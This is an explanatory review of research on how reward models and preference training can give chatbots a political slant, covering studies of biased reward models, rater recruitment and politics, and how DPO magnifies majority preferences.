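The closest test is *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), for which Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for heavy government subsidies for health care, and the right-leaning one says private markets are still the best way to make it affordable (MIT News, *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*). The researchers scored the statements with three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data, the largest with 13 billion parameters. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher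 rewards on average.

The researchers then tried to remove opinion from the training by training new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts generated by AI models. A true statement might be that the British Museum is in London, and a false one that the Danube is in Africa. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still favoured the left-leaning statements, and the larger models usually did so more strongly.

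They searched the datasets for political content by keyword and read the results. About 2% of the misconceptions dataset was political, as was less than 1% of each of the others, and they removed all of it before training. They also tested whether style could cause the political lean. If false statements contained more words like "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could pick up a political lean from grammar. So they trained a very simple classifier that uses only runs of up to three words. On the AI-generated facts, it leaned much as the reward models did, so style may well explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to that of the reward models.

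The size of the lean also varied by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of the topic's effect and the overall effect in Fulay and colleagues' regression. A positive number means that left-leaning statements got the higher reward. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
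| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Infrastructure | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Income inequality | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

These figures fit the toy example badly. A reward model that had learned to favor answers sympathetic to disadvantaged groups should show its strongest lean on LGBTQ+ rights, immigration and income inequality. The models trained on preferences showed theirs on climate change, animal rights and infrastructure. The estimates are noisy enough that the order in the middle of the column means little, but the gap between climate change and immigration is too large to dismiss. Perhaps these models had learned something broader, such as favoring answers meant to prevent harm. That might cover animals and the climate, but it is a guess made after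 seeing the results.

The models trained on facts are stronger evidence against the idea. They leaned left even though their training included no raters' opinions, so a lopsided mix of topics in preference data can't explain their lean.

Fulay and colleagues do not establish the cause. The base models may already have linked left-leaning statements with truth, or with the kind of text that contains true statements, and training on facts may have exposed that link. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one purpose can bring out unintended biases.

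The statements themselves may also explain why a reward model favours the left-leaning side. In the published sample, a left-leaning promise that clean energy will create jobs is paired with a right-leaning complaint that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. If the left-leaning statements are generally more upbeat, a reward model could favour them for their tone. Fulay and colleagues concede that they cannot entirely rule out a systematic difference in style. An automatic check with a small Google model also found the right-leaning statements less clearly conservative than the left-leaning ones were liberal.

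The study shows that a reward model can lean politically after training on data with almost no politics in it, but it does not show that the choice of topics caused the lean. Showing that would require training reward models on the same raters' choices with different proportions of prompts about insults and about politics, then comparing the results.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested how changing the content of narrow, non-political training data would shift a chatbot's political answers. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's open chatbot Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one on 98 examples that named teams from coastal states as favourites and the other on 99 examples that named teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative, and then asked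 both to rate their support for nine causes, parties and policies from 0 to 9.

The answers changed considerably, but not as predicted. The original chatbot rated its support for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency, at 5, while both copies often rated it at 0. Both copies also gave answers more supportive of gun rights than the original's, and both expressed support for abortion. On most questions the two copies resembled each other more than either resembled the original, with no clear lean to the left or the right.

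The resemblance suggests that the teams' region had little effect and that the two copies changed because of something common to their training. Terry offers two possible explanations. The first is that both sets of examples trained the model to state opinions flatly, whereas the original usually denied having any. The second is that the training seems to have damaged the models, since they often could not explain their ratings. After one copy rated gay marriage 1 out of 9, it sometimes defended the score, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes argued for marriage equality. Training a third copy on opinions unrelated to region, such as favourite ice creams, would help to separate the explanations.

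The experiment used example answers, not preference pairs, so it bears only indirectly on raters. Terry's models changed their political answers after training on sport, but nobody could have predicted the direction from the content. This is a reason not to assume that models follow human associations. People link the South with conservatism and might expect a model to do the same, just as they might expect a preference for defending minorities to carry over into support for immigration.

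### The answers on offer

How much a reward model can learn about politics from a rater's vote depends on how much the chosen and rejected answers differ in the position they take, as opposed to their style.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that this gap is often close to zero in ordinary practice. The team, mostly from Meta, wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. For most of the prompts, they prepared answers that differed along one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which prioritize individual autonomy. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling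 with a loss" might want comfort that draws on their faith, or might prefer to hear that healing takes time.

The polling company YouGov showed 20 prompts each to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each one, people chose among four answers: one from each end of a scale, a balanced one, and the standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Choices varied widely in every country, and sizeable groups preferred each combination of values.

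The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o judge where the answers fell on the two scales. In English, all 21 gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. That figure leaves out cases where people picked the standard Llama answer, so fewer people would probably be unhappy with ordinary answers than it suggests. Even so, the models' answers varied much less than the preferences of the people who use them.

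Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness, or by running several models, but neither method adds much variety to the values the answers express. When the researchers drew four answers from one model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably make the values more varied.

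They also tested how this affects training. They took the prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with an AI rater that consistently tried to pick whichever answer was closer to a given value, such as traditional values. With answers sampled in the usual way, four different training methods failed to move a model noticeably towards that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The trained models beat the originals about half the time. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" and repeated the test. This time the trained models won 70% to 90% of the time. The AI rater mislabelled about a fifth of the pairs or fewer, but it labelled every dataset, so its mistakes can't explain the difference.

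A panel made up entirely of religious traditionalists would therefore have had little effect on a model trained in the usual way, because the raters would rarely have seen a traditional answer to choose. A developer might then blame the raters for a slant they had little chance to correct.

Zhang and colleagues used the improved method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. They fixed some prompts in advance so that many people judged the same answers, and raters wrote the rest.

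### What the datasets reward

Movva and colleagues examined seven datasets, including Community Alignment, PRISM and HH-RLHF, but left out questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems. They represented each pair of answers by the numerical difference between them and trained a small network to describe that difference using about four recurring features per pair. They used a language model to name each feature, such as "uses emojis". They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen over another of the same length.

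One method separates what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same request to talk about their values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers came from 21 models sampled separately and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote deliberately varied answers that differed in content, such as whether they suggested luxury or budget options, were optimistic or critical, or emphasized social justice or practical tips.

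This limits what we can learn about politics from PRISM, even though it includes questions on abortion and Gaza. Its raters preferred answers that gave substantive information about abortion, which raised the chance of winning by 11 points, and neutral language, which raised it by 9. Flat assertions of opinion lowered the chance by 8 points, and refusals to express any view lowered it by 14. These preferences concern how to discuss a controversy, and a model could satisfy all of them without favouring either side.

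Datasets can also favor opposite behaviors. In HH-RLHF, an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. On LMArena, a public site where users compare models, refusing a request made an answer 31 points less likely to win, the largest effect there, and the winner was often sexual or otherwise harmful. It is therefore not safe to assume, as in the toy example, that 90% will defend the insulted group. The share depends on where the votes come from, and developers often mix several datasets.

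A modest number of pairs can greatly change how a reward model rates answers. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, and it picked a safe answer out of four 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs in which a refusal had lost most clearly to a harmful answer, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other tests.

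Community Alignment contains the closest real case to the toy example, but in the opposite political direction. Answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the centre or on the left. In one example, someone asks what to wear to a formal event, and an answer recommends renting clothes to protect the planet. In another, someone wants help building a first website and gets advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. Such answers presumably lost more often because the raters wanted an answer to their question. The method that gave raters a real choice of values also produced answers that promoted values nobody had asked about.

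Politics may partly explain the dislike, because its strength differed between raters with different political views. A reward model could learn from these votes that people dislike talk of sustainability in general. Movva and colleagues warn that it might then give lower scores to such talk even where it is relevant, as in answers about the environment, but they do not report having seen this happen.

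## Who the raters are and how their views affect their ratings

Movva and colleagues found that raters with different politics disliked talk of sustainability to different degrees, so it matters who does the rating. The published accounts give no sign that AI companies hire raters for their politics. But they select raters in several steps, and each step can favour some opinions over others even if nobody asks about politics.

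### Recruitment and screening

A company can hire raters itself, pay a contractor firm to supply them, or post tasks on a crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people take small paid jobs. This choice largely determines where the applicants live. For its early work on summarising text, OpenAI hired and trained its own raters. The 21 who answered an optional survey had a range of nationalities and ethnic backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Two years later, OpenAI found raters for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a similar survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a degree.

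These percentages represent very few people. The 22% who were Filipino amount to about four raters, and roughly half the team did not answer. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) still apply the figures to the whole workforce, writing in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that half of all OpenAI's crowdworkers are Filipino or Bangladeshi. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics.

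Applicants usually have to pass a test. Some projects keep only raters who agree closely with experts, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field. OpenAI's test for InstructGPT is the best-documented example, and Ouyang and colleagues describe four parts:

- Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance by being toxic, sexual, violent or political. OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
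- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured how often they agreed with the researchers.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups between them, but could not legally hire people by demographic.

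OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, though it did not apply these cutoffs strictly. Applicants therefore did well if they largely agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which speech is sensitive. If liberals and conservatives disagree about this, such a test favours whichever side agrees with the researchers more often.

Small differences in pass rates can add up over several screening stages. In a made-up example, 100 liberals and 100 conservatives apply for a rating job with three stages, and 60% of the liberals but only 50% of the conservatives pass each one. About 22 liberals and 12 or 13 conservatives remain, so the team is 63% liberal. It would lean conservative instead if the company's labels were closer to conservatives' judgements.

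OpenAI's data offer some evidence that its screening made little difference. The company hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers, gave them no screening test and kept their choices out of the training data. These unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the screened raters. If the test had selected like-minded people, one would expect the screened raters to agree more. The researchers also split the screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

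But these comparisons mostly concern everyday writing. Text generation and brainstorming made up 57% of the prompts, and raters flagged answers for expressing an opinion or a moral judgement too rarely for the researchers to compare models on this. Two groups of raters could agree about short stories but disagree about immigration, and OpenAI's figures would not show it.

Companies can also push raters toward the company's own judgments after hiring them. Seventy full-time crowdworkers supplied by a data company labelled *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers. The researchers inspected the labels in batches and accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of it. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Part of the rise came from clearer categories, which the researchers introduced after deciding that their original definition of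 harm was too simple. The workers may also have learned to give the labels that the researchers would accept. Either way, the finished labels reflect the researchers' idea of harm more closely than the workers' first attempts did.

### Who stays and whose choices count

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic chose its early crowdworkers. The company invited workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. From the roughly 20 most prolific, who together had produced about 80% of the data, it kept those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also have better judgement. The researchers did not select for agreement, and largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When they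 later compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched only about 63% of the time.

This method avoids selecting people who share the researchers' opinions, but it still changes who the raters are. Of the 28 selected workers in the company's demographic table, 89% were under 45, compared with 59% of 115 general workers. The selected group was also less white (68% against 82%) and somewhat more likely to have a degree. Nobody set out to hire younger people. Because the table does not cover politics, a political shift of the same size could have gone unnoticed.

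A group of 20 is also too small for individual opinions to average out reliably. If 20 people were drawn at random from an evenly divided population, one side would have at least 13 of them about a quarter of the time. Anthropic's data on harmful answers also came mostly from a small group. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the attempts to make the company's models misbehave. Two thirds of the workers surveyed had a degree, twice the share in the US census figures. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether workers' backgrounds had affected what they did.

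Quality checks remove more people. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited raters through Prolific, a crowd platform for academic research, and accepted only people whose approval ratings from earlier jobs were above 95%. They then excluded about a quarter of the recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving everything the same rating. These rules are sensible, but approval ratings depend on whether previous clients were satisfied, and a few of the people who gave uniform ratings may have meant them.

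Developers also discard some choices made by raters they keep. OpenAI dropped ties when it trained InstructGPT's reward model, and Anthropic discarded comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest available preference. A rater's judgment that two answers about immigration are equally fair therefore has no effect on the reward model, while a strong preference for either answer does. On political questions, this gives more influence to people who see a clear difference between the sides.

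### Who rates today

Much less is public about today's raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. One of its ten questions was how the companies hire, select and prepare raters. The documents mostly explained how raters recorded their preferences, with few details of how companies selected or trained them, or of how their backgrounds might influence the data. Chalkidis criticises recent documents in particular for not disclosing how companies collect human feedback, so a 2022 paper about some 40 contractors is still the usual source on the subject.

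Cox reported in 2026 that OpenAI has thousands of contractors, but there are no public figures on how many are general crowdworkers and how many are specialists in fields such as medicine or law. A shift towards specialists could change the contractors' political mix, because more of them would have advanced degrees and come from certain professions.

Ordinary users also provide preferences. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI uses the choices to train future reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reports that people in 193 countries could give the company feedback by January 2024, and describes this as a significant gain in diversity. However, users who respond may differ from those who don't, and outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI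 gives their choices.

### The politics of crowdworkers

Most of the evidence on raters' politics comes from academic studies of crowd platforms, because academics ask about politics and publish the answers. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) recruited 641 Americans through Mechanical Turk, of whom 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. A second group of 173 was 54% liberal and 30% conservative. Ali and colleagues recruited a sample that was about half American and half German, of whom 54% were liberal or fairly liberal, 27% centrist and 19% conservative or fairly conservative. The Democrats had 281 supporters in the sample and the Republicans 193. Among German parties, the Greens had 135 supporters and the Christian Democrats, a much larger party, had 56.

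Both teams had tried to recruit a politically varied group, so an ordinary sample from the same platforms might lean further left. A company that hired American crowdworkers without considering politics would probably end up with more liberals than conservatives because of the platform it used.

People who sign up for academic studies may differ from the contractors who rate answers for a living. American political labels also fit some raters poorly. In a survey of InstructGPT's raters, most respondents came from outside the United States, and a liberal majority on Mechanical Turk is no guide to how someone in Dhaka or Manila would judge an answer about gun control.

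### Whether views change ratings

A liberal majority among raters can cause a slant only if liberals and conservatives rate the same text differently. Sap and colleagues tested whether they do, before chatbots were widely used, by asking 641 participants to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people (one asked why there was no white history month), five used the African American English dialect, and five contained swearwords that did not refer to any group.

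Conservatives tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less offensive and less racist than liberals did. The correlations with conservatism were −0.37 for offensiveness and −0.44 for racism, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. But conservatives tended to rate the posts in African American English as more toxic, and people with conservative and traditionalist attitudes reacted more strongly to swearing.

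The content of a screening test for sensitivity affects which political side it favours. A test consisting mainly of racial remarks would tend to favour liberals if the company's labels treated such remarks as serious, while one consisting mainly of swearing could favour traditionalists. Ratings from a mostly liberal pool need not produce a liberal system. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic text, scored anti-Black posts more like the participants who held racist beliefs than like those who did not.

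To study how people rate chatbot answers, Ali and colleagues took questions about gender from three existing datasets and had a small model without safety training answer them. For some answers, they told the model to write as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, or to promote equality, so the answers differed in the positions they took as well as in style. This produced 37,884 question-answer pairs, from which the researchers selected 1,761 for rating. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five pairs on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Everyone's pairs were drawn at random from the same pool, so differences between groups should reflect the raters and not the subjects they saw.

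The table compares conservatives' ratings with liberals' after the researchers adjusted for country, gender, age and ethnicity. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means conservatives were more likely than liberals to say an answer had the quality.

| Quality | Odds ratio, conservatives against liberals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 | yes |
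| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | yes |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | no |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | no |
| Toxicity | 0.94 | no |

These effects are modest. If half of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 56% of comparable conservatives did. Some differences by race and age were larger. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.58 for Black participants compared with white participants, and the odds ratio for helpfulness was 0.59 for people in their fifties compared with those aged 18 to 30. Men were less likely than women to see toxicity (odds ratio 0.82) or stereotyping (0.79).

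The two political results may also be partly luck. The researchers estimated 70 group differences across the five qualities and found seven that were statistically significant, but three or four would probably be significant by chance alone. Under the strictest correction for testing so many differences at once, three of the seven would remain significant, but neither of the political ones would.

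These results also don't establish a slant in preference data, because the regression estimates a single shift for each group across all the answers. It shows that conservatives gave somewhat higher marks for sensitivity in general. A rater who adds half a point to every answer still picks the same winner when comparing two, just as adding ten to both rewards leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Raters' politics would affect comparisons only if liberals and conservatives disagreed about which answer deserved the higher mark, and the published regressions do not test this. The results on social media posts are more worrying, because the difference between liberals and conservatives changed direction with the kind of post. Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings, which is a more direct test of whether the differences matter.

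Raters also disagreed a great deal within each political group. Agreement about toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Across all five qualities, participants who rated the same answer gave it different marks in 85.3% of cases. That figure is less informative than the low agreement within groups, because most answers had only about three raters, and three people choosing at random among five options would differ 96% of the time. Liberals often disagreed with each other about whether an answer was toxic, so replacing some of them with conservatives would change individual ratings without necessarily changing the average much.

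### Why demographics are a weak stand-in for political views

Companies that publish anything about their raters usually report age, gender, ethnicity and education. Sap and colleagues measured both demographics and beliefs, so their results show how much demographics alone leave out. The next table shows how strongly several characteristics were linked to rating the prejudiced posts as racist. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that each characteristic could account for alone. The shares overlap, so they can't be added. The figure for gender is approximate because it was converted from a different statistic.

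| Characteristic of the rater | Correlation (ignoring direction) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | about 0.17 | 3% |
| Traditionalism | 0.24 | 6% |
| Political leaning | 0.44 | 19% |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | 0.47 | 22% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 28% |
| Racist beliefs | 0.57 | 33% |

Participants' race had no significant link with these ratings. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did, but both groups found them very offensive on average. A company could therefore balance its raters by gender and race and still have a panel whose views on what counts as racist are heavily skewed to one side.

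Political leaning is a better guide to ratings, but specific beliefs are better still. This is partly because the belief questions are so close to what is being rated. The scale for racist beliefs, for example, in effect measures whether participants think racial inequality exists. In the second group of participants, six people rated each of 571 posts, which is closer to how companies collect labels. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts in this group, but political leaning was not among the significant results. The group was smaller and answered only one question for each belief, so the study may have missed a weak effect.

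A hiring test that asks applicants to flag sensitive speech measures their beliefs about offensive speech quite directly, whereas their party would be only a rough guide to those beliefs. Choosing raters who agree with the company's labels could therefore narrow the range of views on offensive speech more than choosing them by party would.

### Raters' temporary states

A rater's judgement can also change from one day to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress and distress at work could systematically alter what raters reward. They say, for example, that workers who move between labelling harmful content and comparing chatbot answers may carry the strain of one task into the other.

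In their model, a rater in state $s$ gives answer A the score $r(x,A \mid s)$, and the reward model learns from the average over all the states that raters were in:

$$\bar{P}(A \succ B \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,A \mid s) - r(x,B \mid s)\big)\big]$$

If tiredness and cheerfulness push raters' choices in different directions, the effects largely cancel out over many ratings, but they don't if the same working conditions push most raters the same way. Suppose raters choose answer A 50% of the time when rested and 60% of the time when under strain, and they make 40% of their choices under strain. The data will then show a 54% preference for A, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't correct this. Checking whether raters agree with one another won't reveal it either, because most of them have shifted the same way.

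Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain on raters leads to a more emotional, validating tone, which has no obvious political direction. They propose a way to test this, but nobody has yet shown that it happens. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare answers. An audit could have the same raters judge the same pairs of answers under different conditions, including pairs that differ only in political position. Existing datasets help little because they rarely record how long raters had been working or what they had seen beforehand.

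## How training turns raters' choices into a model's slant

Suppose two groups of raters compare pairs of answers about immigration, and each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. Group A chooses the left-leaning answer 80% of the time, and group B chooses it 30% of the time. If 70% of the raters come from group A, the left-leaning answer wins 65% of the comparisons (0.7 × 80% plus 0.3 × 30%). With equal numbers from each group, it wins 55%.

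A chatbot that learns from these choices could end up leaning left 65% of the time, almost always, or no more often than before. The result depends on the training settings, the chatbot's earlier leanings, and whether real preference data contain many pairs like these.

### How training magnifies a majority

The Bradley–Terry formula converts each percentage into a difference between the two answers' rewards:

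$$\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62, \qquad \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Preference optimisation divides this difference by $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, a chatbot trained to the optimum gives the left-leaning answer with probability $\sigma(0.62/\beta)$ for the 70/30 panel and $\sigma(0.20/\beta)$ for the even panel.

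| | Even panel | 70/30 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices for the left-leaning answer | 55% | 65% |
| Chatbot's left-leaning answers, β = 1 | 55% | 65% |
| Chatbot's left-leaning answers, β = 0.1 | 88% | 99.8% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. With 0.1, it almost never gives the kind of answer favored in 35% of the choices. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for both RLHF and DPO, and report that developers typically set the penalty weight, $\beta$, between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even the 55% majority would produce a chatbot that leans left practically every time.

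The chatbot is most sensitive to the mix of raters near the point where their choices split evenly, which in this example is when group A makes up 40% of the panel. With 45% from group A, the left-leaning answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, and a chatbot with $\beta$ = 0.1 gives it 73% of the time. With 35% from group A, the figures are 47.5% and 27%. So a ten-point change in the panel moves the raters' overall choice by five points and the chatbot's by 46. The mix has little effect when the raters' choices are far from an even split. Raising group A's share from 70% to 90% changes the chatbot's figure only from 99.8% to just under 100%, so a company with a very lopsided panel could replace many raters without seeing any difference.

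Developers have a good reason to accept this magnification. If 65% of raters prefer the clearer of two explanations, users presumably want the clearer one every time, not 65% of the time. Slocum and colleagues point out that a low penalty weight works rather like a majority vote and can remove random errors. Researchers think much of the disagreement in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is noise. But the formula treats political disagreements the same way as random errors.

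Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, with one weight for staying close to the starting model and another for keeping the answers varied. When the weight on variety is 1, the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, adjusted for the starting model's leaning. They got the best results from a setting between this and standard training, because answer quality fell as variety increased.

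They also found that after DPO training on HH-RLHF, a version of the open model Mistral-7B kept giving the doctor in its short stories the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Standard training narrowed the model's answers in practice, though this example isn't political.

### How the starting model and a third answer change the result

The example assumed that the starting model had no leaning. If it instead gives the left-leaning answer only 10% of the time, then with $\beta$ = 0.1 the 70/30 panel still takes the chatbot to 98%, but the even panel takes it only to 45%. With a starting rate of 1%, the figures are 83% and 7%. The same narrow majority of raters can therefore produce a mostly left-leaning or a mostly right-leaning chatbot, depending on the starting model's leaning.

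*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines starting models that prefer one answer by 99% to 1%. A chatbot trained from such a model can ignore a minority view almost completely, which the paper calls "preference collapse". This happened in experiments with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Dropping the penalty would not protect the minority view either because, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, the ideal chatbot would then always give the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead.

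A third answer can also change the outcome. If the model sometimes writes a balanced answer, and 60% of raters prefer it to the left-leaning one, the difference in reward is about 0.41. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the chatbot would then choose the balanced answer over the left-leaning one 98% of the time. The raters' politics haven't changed, but training now magnifies their preference for the balanced answer.

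These calculations describe an ideal end point that real training may never reach, so only experiments can show how far a chatbot actually moves.

### Feedback from partisan audiences

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. It tested what would happen if Democrats and Republicans used different chatbots and each company trained its model on its own users' ratings.

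They built the feedback from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. For each of 500 training questions, the model wrote eight answers, each picking one of the survey's options. The researchers then simulated 50 users per question. One copy of the model learned from users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. A simulated Democrat always chose an answer whose option was most popular among real Democrats and rejected one whose option was least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same with real Republicans' answers. The researchers trained both copies with DPO, using $\beta$ = 0.1.

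The researchers tested the copies on 160 questions that neither had seen, chosen because the parties' answers differed widely. On average, the two copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each model. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers relatively more popular among Democrats. If the feedback had no effect on direction, all five runs of a model would show this pattern by chance only about 3% of the time.

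The two copies' answers differed much less in political direction than those percentages might suggest. An option's net Democratic support is the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did. The figures that Törnberg and colleagues used for a later simulation imply that the copies' answers differed by only about 2 to 4.5 percentage points on this measure, averaged over all the questions. Many of the changed answers must have made little political difference or shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected.

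The ideal formula predicts a far larger split. With 90% of simulated users on one side and $\beta$ = 0.1, two fully trained copies should give opposite answers to almost every training question on which the parties' favourites differ. Some of the shortfall arose because the test questions were new to the models, but the training was also short. When the researchers used the same feedback but cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to a third and made one pass through the data instead of two, the copies gave different answers to only five of the 160 questions for Qwen (3.1%) and six for Mistral (3.8%).

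### Effects on excluded topics

A company might try to limit the influence of its raters' politics by leaving a sensitive subject out of the preference data. To test whether this works, Törnberg and colleagues sorted the questions into four areas: the economy and welfare, cultural issues (including immigration), the workings of government and the media, and foreign policy. They removed one area at a time from training, then tested the models on the omitted area.

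Qwen's two copies still gave different answers to 39.8% of the questions in the areas left out of training with one wording of the instructions, and to 33.7% with another. The political direction was as expected in every run, and the directional difference was between about two thirds and a little over four fifths as large as when training covered all four areas. Mistral shifted consistently in the expected direction only on economic questions. For GPT-OSS, the direction varied with the subject and the wording. Some of these tests were very small, with only eight questions on foreign policy.

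These results show that feedback on some political subjects can change answers on others, at least in one small model. They support the worry that feedback can affect answers on subjects raters didn't judge, but they don't show that feedback on non-political subjects changes political answers. The training questions were the most partisan ones available, so the model may have learned only which party's answers to favour.

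### More feedback and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to study the effect of the amount of feedback. As they increased the number of simulated users from 10 to 20 to 50 per question, the share of questions with different answers rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. The users' opinions did not become more extreme. But each extra user added another record, so the model trained for longer, which may explain the increase.

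They then replaced part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the survey population as a whole:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

If the survey population is about evenly split between the parties, pooling half the feedback creates audiences split roughly 70/30 and 30/70. The two copies still gave different answers to about one question in six. With full pooling, both copies drew their feedback from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% disagreement roughly indicates how often two copies differ by chance. The main experiment had no such comparison. Chance might also explain most of the 3.1% and 3.8% disagreement in the larger models under lighter training, though chance variation may differ in those models. The researchers ran each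 condition in the pooling experiment only once, with one model, so the steady decline in disagreement is more convincing than any single figure.

A balanced set of raters can also teach a model to treat users differently depending on their party. In another single-run experiment, Törnberg and colleagues gave models equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback and stated the user's party in every record. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly 19% to 24% of new questions, compared with only 3% to 4% for Qwen. Mistral's copies had diverged least in the main experiment and Qwen's most, so models may differ in whether partisan feedback shifts their answers for everyone or teaches them to tailor answers to the user.

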